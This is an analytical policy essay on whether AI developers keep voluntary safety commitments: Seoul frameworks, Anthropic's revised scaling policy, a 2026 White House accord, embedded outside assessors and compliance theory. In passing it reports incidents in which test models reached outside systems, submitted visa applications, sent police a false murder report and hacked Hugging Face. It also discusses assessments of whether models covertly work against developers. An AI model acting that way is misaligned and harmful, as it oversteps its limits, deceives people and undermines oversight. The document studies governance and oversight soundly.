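The promises of May 2024 were easier to check because they called for a document by a deadline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which lists 16 signatories. Nine had also made the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and xAI from the United States.

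Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives 10 February 2025 as the deadline for companies to publish their safety policies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, kept a list of the companies that had done so. The table combines an early version of that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with the 12 companies named in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

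| Result | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published for the Paris summit or earlier | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Other documents only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the 16 original signatories published something that METR counted as a framework. The other six had still not done so ten months after the deadline, though IBM had summarised its existing rules on AI and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul. Magic had published a framework by the time of METR's early list, and Nvidia published one later, but 01.AI and MiniMax were still missing from the list in December.

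Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the ten, had already published their frameworks in 2023, so the promise made no difference to whether they had one. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* asked developers for a framework "unless they have already done so". Several others published in the last days before the summit, so the deadline probably affected at least when they published.

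The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracked the signatories, concluded that most of them had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, which had published no framework, as well as Meta and xAI, which had each published one. This is a stricter test than METR's list, because a company could publish a framework on time and still omit much of what it had promised to include.

### The quality of the frameworks

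Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed the contents of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

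The researchers acknowledge that a young industry could hardly match the nuclear industry's paperwork, so they also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice already in use at any of the 12 on each criterion. It would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

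The Seoul text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that the companies gave no way to measure. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development. A company that used this wording for a pause could consider one, decide against it and still meet its commitment.

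Anthropic scored 80 per cent in Wang and colleagues' White House study but 34 per cent in Stelling and colleagues' study. The first looked for public evidence of the actions that a loosely worded text called for, while the second compared a company's written rules with a demanding ideal. Neither score measures how often staff followed the rules. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices.

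A company without a framework of its own may still be subject to government rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu a failing grade, but noted that China already regulates advanced AI, so Chinese companies rely less on publishing their own policies.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The commitments were also unclear about when a company had to report on a new model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 and called it an experimental release. It published a short account of the model's safety about three weeks later and a longer report at the end of April. That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including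 by AISI.

The Seoul text calls for "public transparency" about how companies carry out their promises but sets no deadline for a report on a particular model. The White House commitments required reports on significant public releases, also without a deadline. Read literally, both texts may have allowed Google's delay of a few weeks.

The critics have the better argument about the purpose of these promises. Companies had agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and outsiders cannot judge that assessment until the report is published. The "experimental" label doesn't change this, because the public could already use the model. Google's answer about safety checks doesn't fully address the complaint either, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still publish the results late.

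### How a company changes its own promise

A developer can rewrite its safety framework alone, whereas an agency normally needs its partner's consent to amend an MOU. The Seoul text allowed developers to do this, provided that they publish and explain their changes. Some flexibility is sensible, because a threshold that seemed reasonable in 2023 may turn out to be based on the wrong measure.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy's wording was less firm than many summaries of it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause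 dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external reviews. Anthropic (2026) said the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

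Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that a board member preferred responding flexibly to following a rule that limited the company's options. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

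This argument has some force. If Anthropic stopped and a less careful rival built an equally dangerous model a few months later, the pause would have done little for safety, and Anthropic might have lost its influence over the industry. But every other developer can use the same argument. If each company waits for its rivals to stop, none will stop, even if all would prefer a pause. Stelling and colleagues had warned about this problem. They found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

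Before Anthropic made its safeguards depend on other companies, Google had said in its February 2025 framework that adopting its own safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

It is debatable whether a conditional pause is compatible with the Seoul commitments. Companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they cannot control, with no exception for competition. They may change their "approaches" to keeping the promise, but this does not allow them to abandon it. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can comply by raising one. The Seoul text names nobody to decide whether a company has gone too far.

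Anthropic was at least open about the change, whereas FDA disregarded its 1974 seafood agreement without amending it. Anthropic publishes its old policies alongside the new ones, with changes marked in most of them, so anyone can see what it dropped. Its list of policies shows three further revisions by 26 May 2026, roughly one a month. Few outsiders have time to check a company's conduct against rules that change so often.

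### Ratings in 2026

By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the index using 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Three companies failed, including xAI and Mistral, which had both signed the Seoul commitments. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B− and Mistral got an F.

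Anthropic ranked first in the same report that criticised it for weakening its pledge. The grades compare companies' current policies and practices with what the reviewers would like to see, so a company can break or withdraw a promise and still outscore rivals that promised less. The grades therefore do not measure how well companies keep their promises.

The reviewers are not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

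Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models prevent a few companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone. This criticism is reasonable for some indicators, because a developer cannot monitor a model that others run on their own computers. But Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and Meta had published one even though it also released model weights openly.

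## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed another set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

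Three of the six companies, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had each recently disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. The accord is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

### What the companies promised

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control.

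The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent "auditor or evaluator" checks the monitoring from outside. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

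The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but said they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A lawyer's analysis on Mondaq found that it includes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. CAISI therefore has no formal role in it. The accord also sets no dates and leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, how auditors should test and whether anyone must publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor either.

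### The task force and incident reports

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the president and his chief of staff. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

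The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. It is also reviewing how agencies find out about hacks and other failures involving AI.

Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Anthropic's model also sent police in Philadelphia a false report of a murder, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The task force responded in a statement that companies had a national security duty to report such incidents and repair the harm, that this duty was not optional, and that it would not tolerate late reports.

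A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, even in a statement that reads like an order. RMF24 points out that the statement named no penalties. In a television interview on 17 October, Clayton said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". The task force was still considering mandatory reporting at the time, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

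The government has other ways to pressure a company. Ferguson's FTC can open an investigation, and the Commerce Department had already used export controls against Anthropic in June. A developer that ignored the statement would be taking a risk, even if it broke no rule.

Penalties would not solve every problem with reporting, because a company can report only what its own monitoring has caught. Anthropic detected the incidents in late September, about four months after the first visa application. The duty to report therefore depends on the first layer of control in the accord.

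### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Two of the signatories had already promised outsiders more than the accord requires. In September Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as its employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company and can see training records and internal tools.

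In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment caused concern about how close companies were to building new models without human help. METR was an outside group examining a signatory, but it looked mainly at the pace of research, whereas the accord asks auditors to check whether safety controls work.

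On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records |
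| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, records of what it did and the alerts it set off |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their written reasoning and some internal tests |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

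These terms are a clear improvement on earlier practice. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated the company and had six days on site. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under the new agreement. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and the two sides plan to follow with a fuller assessment in 2027.

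But the assessors do not have the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any request for more access. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that conversations with employees matter because they reveal an assessor's blind spots.

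Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list.

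Some restrictions are reasonable, because a person with an employee's access could leak model weights or trade secrets. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff partly for security. Letting the company choose which employees an assessor may talk to freely is harder to justify, because it may leave out the employees with the most worrying information.

### The right to publish

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

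Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds a serious fault in one. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there.

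Both organisations can therefore tell readers what evidence is missing, even when they cannot obtain it. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The developers' testing agreements with CAISI provide for no similar public disclosure.

Goodfire, by contrast, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its work to make their models safer, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well improve safety, but a firm that helps fix a model is badly placed to audit the result.

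ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said these efforts "also support" its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI can satisfy the accord without meeting the pledge, because the accord does not specify how much access an assessor should get.

The accord's effect is also uncertain. Altman made his pledge 17 days before the signing, so OpenAI would probably have invited some outside assessors anyway. The accord may have led to the agreements sooner, or given OpenAI an easier promise to cite.

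### Who sets the standard, who pays and who can stop a release

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The lawyer writing on Mondaq defends it in more detail, noting that banks and public companies already use the same arrangement, in which managers run the controls, an internal team and an outsider test them, and directors oversee the process. The lawyer adds that a duty to have working controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which could soon be out of date. Board oversight matters because managers may be tempted to release a profitable model before they have dealt with its risks. If the arrangement works, Congress could later turn it into law.

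This case depends on the quality of the audits, and for now the companies set the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might agree to examine only a few safeguards, and customers might take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would gain from such rules. Her point about narrow audits is still sound, and OpenAI's agreements partly support it. OpenAI says this first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards, so its board may learn little from the assessments about the biological and chemical threats that the accord also names.

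Developers could agree on a common standard, but Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that regular meetings among competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

The accord does not settle who pays the auditor either. An evaluator that relies on a developer's fees has the same conflict of interest that FDA suspected in the fisheries inspectors. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but accountants work under professional rules on independence that AI evaluators mostly lack. Transluce avoids part of this conflict by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI also controls Transluce's access to its models, and even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to offend a developer whose models it wants to evaluate again.

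The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. An auditor can only report, and the accord does not require the board committee to delay a model when the auditor finds a serious fault. The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but directors could decide that a fix after release is good enough. Directors may be able to block a release under the company's own rules, though the accord does not give them that power.

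### The targets set in December

On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and set the first deadlines. CNA (2026) and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quote the White House's statement. Sputnik is Russian state media, but its quotations are consistent with CNA's account. The White House used stronger verbs for some targets than for others.

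| Deadline | Wording of the target | What an outsider could check | Compliance on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Companies agreed to "form an internal team" | Who leads it, how many staff it has and whether it reports to the managers it checks | A new name for existing safety staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" | The auditor's name, fee, scope, access and right to publish | A contract that covers one minor safeguard |
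| 31 December 2026 | They "agreed to announce" a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | Whether each control has a date and a test | A list of measures the company already takes |
| 31 January 2027 | They "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" for controls | The text of the standards, and whether a model could fail them | An old safety framework under a new title |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" to review compliance | The date, the members' ties to management and what they decided | A meeting with no auditor's report to discuss |

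The statement's weakest wording applies to the board committee, the only layer that might be able to overrule management. Companies only aim to hold the committee's meeting by the end of January, so a company that misses the date can say that it aimed to meet it. The companies must announce a plan for their technical controls by the end of December, but the statement gives no date by which those controls must work.

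Outsiders can make these checks only if the companies publish the details, and the companies agreed to announce only the plan for technical controls. A company could meet every other target in private, and the public would have to rely on the company's word or the White House's.

Even so, the deadlines improve on the unmonitored commitments of 2023. This time officials met the companies again within ten weeks and gave them dates. The task force can ask for evidence at each deadline, although its report is due the day after the second one.

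OpenAI has a head start because it reached its agreements with outside assessors before the White House set any deadline, though it is unclear whether an unpaid evaluator such as Transluce counts as an auditor the company has "hired". If the White House accepts the Safety and Security Committee as the board committee the accord calls for, OpenAI only needs to hold a meeting by 31 January. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, so the committee might have Transluce's findings before that deadline. Apollo's four months will not end before mid-March, even if its team started work on the day OpenAI announced the agreement.

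## What decides whether an agreement is kept, and how far this holds for AI

Seven conditions might explain why organisations keep some agreements and let others lapse. The table shows how far each condition applied to ten agreements and orders. "Part" means a condition applied to only some clauses, or existed on paper but had little effect. The ratings are judgements, and another reader might rate several of them one step higher or lower.

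| Agreement | Result | Specific task and date | Funded owner | Regular outside measurement | Cost of defaulting | Mutual need | Superior who decides | Survived new leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food inspection, 1999 | Routine exchange lapsed | Part | No | No | No | Part | No | Part |
| Bomb investigations, 2004–08 | Mostly not followed | Part | Part | No | No | No | Part | No |
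| Agencies' AI plans, 2019 order | 5 of 41 filed | Yes | No | No | No | No | Part | No |
| Agencies' AI plans, 2023 order | 55 of 86 filed | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Part |
| Carmakers' braking promise | All 20 kept it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | No | Yes |
| English health pledges | Little clearly new | Part | Unclear | Part | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Securities regulators' evidence | Thousands of requests a year | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
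| AI testing agreements | Models tested, British access disputed | Part | Part | No | Part | Part | No | Part |
| AI developers' promises, 2023–24 | Partly kept, some pledges dropped | Part | Unclear | Part | Part | No | No | Part |
| White House accord, 2026 | Too early to judge | Part | Unclear | No | Part | No | Part | Too early |

Neither of the two best results depended on a common superior. Nobody could give orders to all 20 carmakers or all 130 securities regulators, whereas the FBI and ATF shared an Attorney General and still fought over bomb investigations because his deputy's office did not settle the dispute. A precise date was not enough to ensure that the 2019 order on AI was carried out. Mutual need helps explain why securities regulators answer each other's requests, but the carmakers did not need each other.

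In both successful cases, outsiders could quickly notice a failure, from the carmakers' published percentages or from an unanswered request. Both agreements also outlasted changes of leadership, though this may be more a result of their success than a cause of it. A new director is unlikely to stop work that staff do every week, but may never hear of an agreement that staff have forgotten.

The table cannot show how much each condition contributes. Even if each of the seven conditions were either present or absent, they could combine in 128 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of those.

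### Three explanations

Much of the research on why parties keep their promises concerns treaties, which are binding but often have no court that can force a state to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argued that parties defect when it pays. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements usually give each party more to gain by cheating, so they need heavier punishments. In simplified form, a party has reason to comply if:

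chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from defaulting

This fits several of the cases. The carmakers had little to gain by leaving out a cheap braking system that helped their safety ratings, so bad publicity may have been enough to hurry the slowest ones. When NHTSA asked for much better systems, their trade association sued. Securities regulators have been slower to sign the version of their agreement that requires more intrusive powers. The pledges that four leading AI companies weakened or dropped were promises to pause, and pausing could cost them more than almost anything else they had promised.

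It is harder to see what ATF gained by failing to report its own cases to a database it had fought to control. If saved effort counted as a gain, every lapse would bring a gain and no case could prove the theory wrong.

In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) thought that states seldom break treaties by calculated choice. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time that social and economic changes take. They proposed clarifying duties, making conduct more transparent and helping parties that lack the means to comply, with only a small role for sanctions. The securities regulators' screening works this way, telling rejected applicants which legal powers they lack. The rule on who leads a bomb investigation is a clear example of ambiguous wording.

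But lack of capacity can be an excuse, as it probably was for some of the federal agencies that published overdue AI inventories soon after public criticism.

A third explanation is that parties promise only what they already meant to do. Downs and colleagues used it to explain why compliance with treaties looks so high. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested it on members of the International Monetary Fund that had promised not to restrict certain payments. Signatories complied more than other members, but she attributed much of the difference to the conditions that had led them to sign. The explanation also fits many of the English health pledges and Tesla, which already had automatic braking on nearly all its cars. It cannot explain why FDA and USDA stopped training their inspectors together, because both agencies presumably meant to continue when they signed.

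The explanations predict different responses to a remedy. Clearer instructions and more money should help parties that are confused or short of staff, but not a party that benefits from breaking the agreement. If the parties would have done the work anyway, no remedy will add much. The 2019 and 2023 orders on AI are the best natural test among these cases, but they cannot separate the explanations because clearer instructions and closer supervision arrived together.

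### How the explanations combine inside government

Freeman and Rossi's study of American agencies supports parts of the first two explanations. Agencies value their autonomy, and coordination takes staff time, so they may coordinate too little even when the public would benefit. Freeman and Rossi therefore wanted the president to promote coordination more systematically. One of their main examples of success is the car standards that EPA and NHTSA issued together in 2010. EPA had authority over greenhouse gases and NHTSA over fuel economy, so the agencies needed each other. The White House pressed them to produce consistent rules, and the result was a binding regulation.

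Evidence from Iran, which has a very different government, is similar. *Challenges of Memorandum of Understanding as a tool for strengthening intersectoral collaboration* (Damari, Rostamigooran and Farshad, 2019) analysed group discussions between officials from the health ministry and four other ministries, including agriculture and education. The health ministry had signed many memoranda, but it was unclear whether anyone followed them up, and many ended without any effect on joint programmes.

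The officials' complaints fit all three explanations. Some partners used memoranda to waste time and hide their disagreements. Other memoranda had no budget, or described each side's duties so broadly that staff did not understand what to do. Some listed an organisation's existing duties as if they were new tasks, and the officials recommended leaving these out. The officials also said that senior managers gave memoranda little support, especially if they had not signed them, which may explain why a change of leadership can be so damaging.

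These views come from people who wrote memoranda, who have reason to blame budgets and superiors more than their own drafting. The study does not rank the obstacles or measure how often each caused a failure. Still, American auditors found many of the same problems by examining records and visiting field offices, so the complaints are probably not limited to Iran.

Damari and colleagues also cite research on Baltimore health agencies that found outside pressure may persuade organisations to sign a memorandum but does less to keep them working on it. This is a reason for caution about the White House accord, which companies signed during a political crisis over their models' behaviour.

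### Limits of the evidence

Auditors tend to examine programmes that somebody suspects are failing. Suppose agencies make 1,000 agreements and keep 800 of them. If auditors examine one in 50 of the kept agreements and one in five of the broken ones, they will see 16 that were kept and 40 that were broken. The failure rate in their reports would be 71 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

The same bias can also mislead people about causes. Auditors who find that a failed agreement had no budget may blame the missing budget. If most successful agreements lack a budget too, that conclusion is wrong, but auditors who rarely look at successes won't discover this.

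Few of the cases have a comparison group like the one Silvers used for the securities agreement, and nobody has made a similar comparison for the food agencies or the AI developers. To compare developers, researchers would need records of what each company did before it signed, or a set of similar companies that never signed. Such a set would be hard to find because there are so few companies of this kind.

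Better data on agencies would help. The outline of an ACUS project covers how agencies monitor memoranda and resolve conflicts under them, but only for memoranda that involve regulatory authority over matters such as permits and prosecutions. CAISI has no such authority, so its agreements with developers would need a separate study.

### Which conditions carry over to AI institutes

Agreements between AI institutes would benefit from setting a specific task as much as agreements between food inspectors do. A useful successor to the UK–US memorandum would state how many days each institute gets with a new model and what happens if one government needs the model first. But the institutes can't guarantee that access themselves, because the developers control the models.

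Agreements on AI also need an owner with funding, because joint work can go only as fast as the weaker partner allows, and CAISI has far less money than AISI.

Outside measurement is harder, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker. A parliamentary committee or GAO could still publish how many models an institute requested, how many it received, and how many days before release it received each one. These figures would reveal little about any model's weaknesses, and they would have made the dispute over British access much easier to follow.

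Mutual need is weaker between CAISI and AISI than among securities regulators. CAISI could learn from AISI's tests and research, but the White House can obtain American models without British help. If AISI stopped sharing its work in protest, it would damage a partnership it depends on more than the Americans do. The threat to stop cooperating, which helps hold securities regulators to their agreements, is therefore not very credible from AISI.

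No one has authority over both governments, so ministers have to settle disputes, and the outcome depends on their relationship at the time. A new administration can also change its institute's purpose, as both governments have done. The institutes' agreements are therefore more likely to last for work on shared methods and public models than for access to a model that one government wants to keep to itself for a while.

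### Which conditions carry over to developers

Specific tasks and dates work well for AI too, as the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks suggests. But the carmakers could work towards the same braking standard for seven years, while a threshold for AI risk may be out of date within months. Developers therefore need a way to revise their promises, and outsiders need a way to tell whether a revision reflects new evidence or just makes the promise easier to keep.

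Large developers can afford to put somebody in charge. It matters more whether that person can overrule a product team that wants to release a model. The accord leaves this open, but OpenAI has a committee with that power. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. The committee consists of part-time board members, but it had still formally asked for delays to two models, according to court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter.

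Outsiders can measure AI models regularly, but they depend on the company for access to unreleased ones, whereas IIHS could buy a car and drive it at a target. There is also less agreement on what to measure with AI. It is easy to tell whether a car slows by 10 mph, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is concealing its intentions.

The cost of defaulting is where the comparison with carmakers is weakest. In an invented example, a new model would earn its developer an extra $10 million a day, and outside testers ask for 30 more days. Waiting would cost the developer:

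30 × $10 million = $300 million

California's law on frontier developers allows a fine of at most $1 million for a single violation. That is less than three hours of those earnings, so the fine by itself would do little to make a developer wait. A developer might still wait because a serious accident could cost it far more than $300 million, or because it fears that the government would restrict its exports, as happened to Anthropic in June.

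Developers can keep most of their promises without each other's help, but an accident at one company can bring lawsuits and regulation on all of them. They therefore share an interest in minimum standards, though each also has a reason to let the others bear the cost of meeting them.

The US government could act as a superior for American developers, and in 2026 it sometimes did. But it also wants them to release powerful models before foreign rivals do, so it may not always rule in favour of caution. A developer's management, new or existing, can rewrite its safety framework at any time unless the company has given an outsider the right to object.

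### Competition, secrecy and a small group of companies

Several features of the AI industry make old agreements an uncertain guide to whether AI companies will keep theirs. The carmakers had years to fit a part that customers wanted, whereas AI developers compete over release dates that may be days apart. A company loses the most by keeping a promise to wait when a rival is about to release a similar model, and that is also when it is most tempted to shorten its tests.

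Secrecy makes it harder to check promises. Some secrecy protects the public, but companies also use it to protect their business. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal district court refused xAI's request, and the company appealed. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, joined a brief asking the appeal court to uphold the decision.

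Competition law can hinder the most useful agreements. If rival companies agree to delay releasing their products, American courts may treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade, even if the companies say its purpose is safety. Each developer can lower this risk by making a separate promise to the government. A legislature can remove most of the risk by requiring the same delay from all developers.

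Dependence on another country's companies mainly affects governments outside the United States and China. They can ask for access or set some conditions for selling in their market. The UK has so far preferred to ask, while the European Union has set conditions. The size of the EU's market gives it some influence, though a developer can delay or withhold a product there.

Other features of the industry should make cooperation easier. The six companies that signed the accord form only 15 pairs, compared with 8,385 for the securities regulators. Journalists and researchers can follow each company closely. But with so few parties, a single absence matters a great deal, and neither Amazon, Microsoft nor any Chinese developer has signed.

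Public attention seems to influence companies, at least for a time. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the day California sued it, and ITPro attributed the agreements to political pressure. Negotiating such terms takes longer than a day, so the lawsuit itself cannot have been the cause, but California had already subpoenaed OpenAI in October.

A threat of law works only if companies believe it. California's attorney general made the threat more believable to other developers by suing OpenAI even though the state benefits so much from the industry. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

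### How promises acquire legal force

Legislators can turn a voluntary document into a legal duty by requiring a company to follow it. California did this with SB 53. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, call it the first law in the country on frontier developers. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers write their own frameworks, but the state can fine them for breaking them. The attorney general's office also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", because such a law needs people who can tell whether a company is complying.

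New York and Illinois have followed with their own statutes, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, notes that California's law is far weaker than the original draft.

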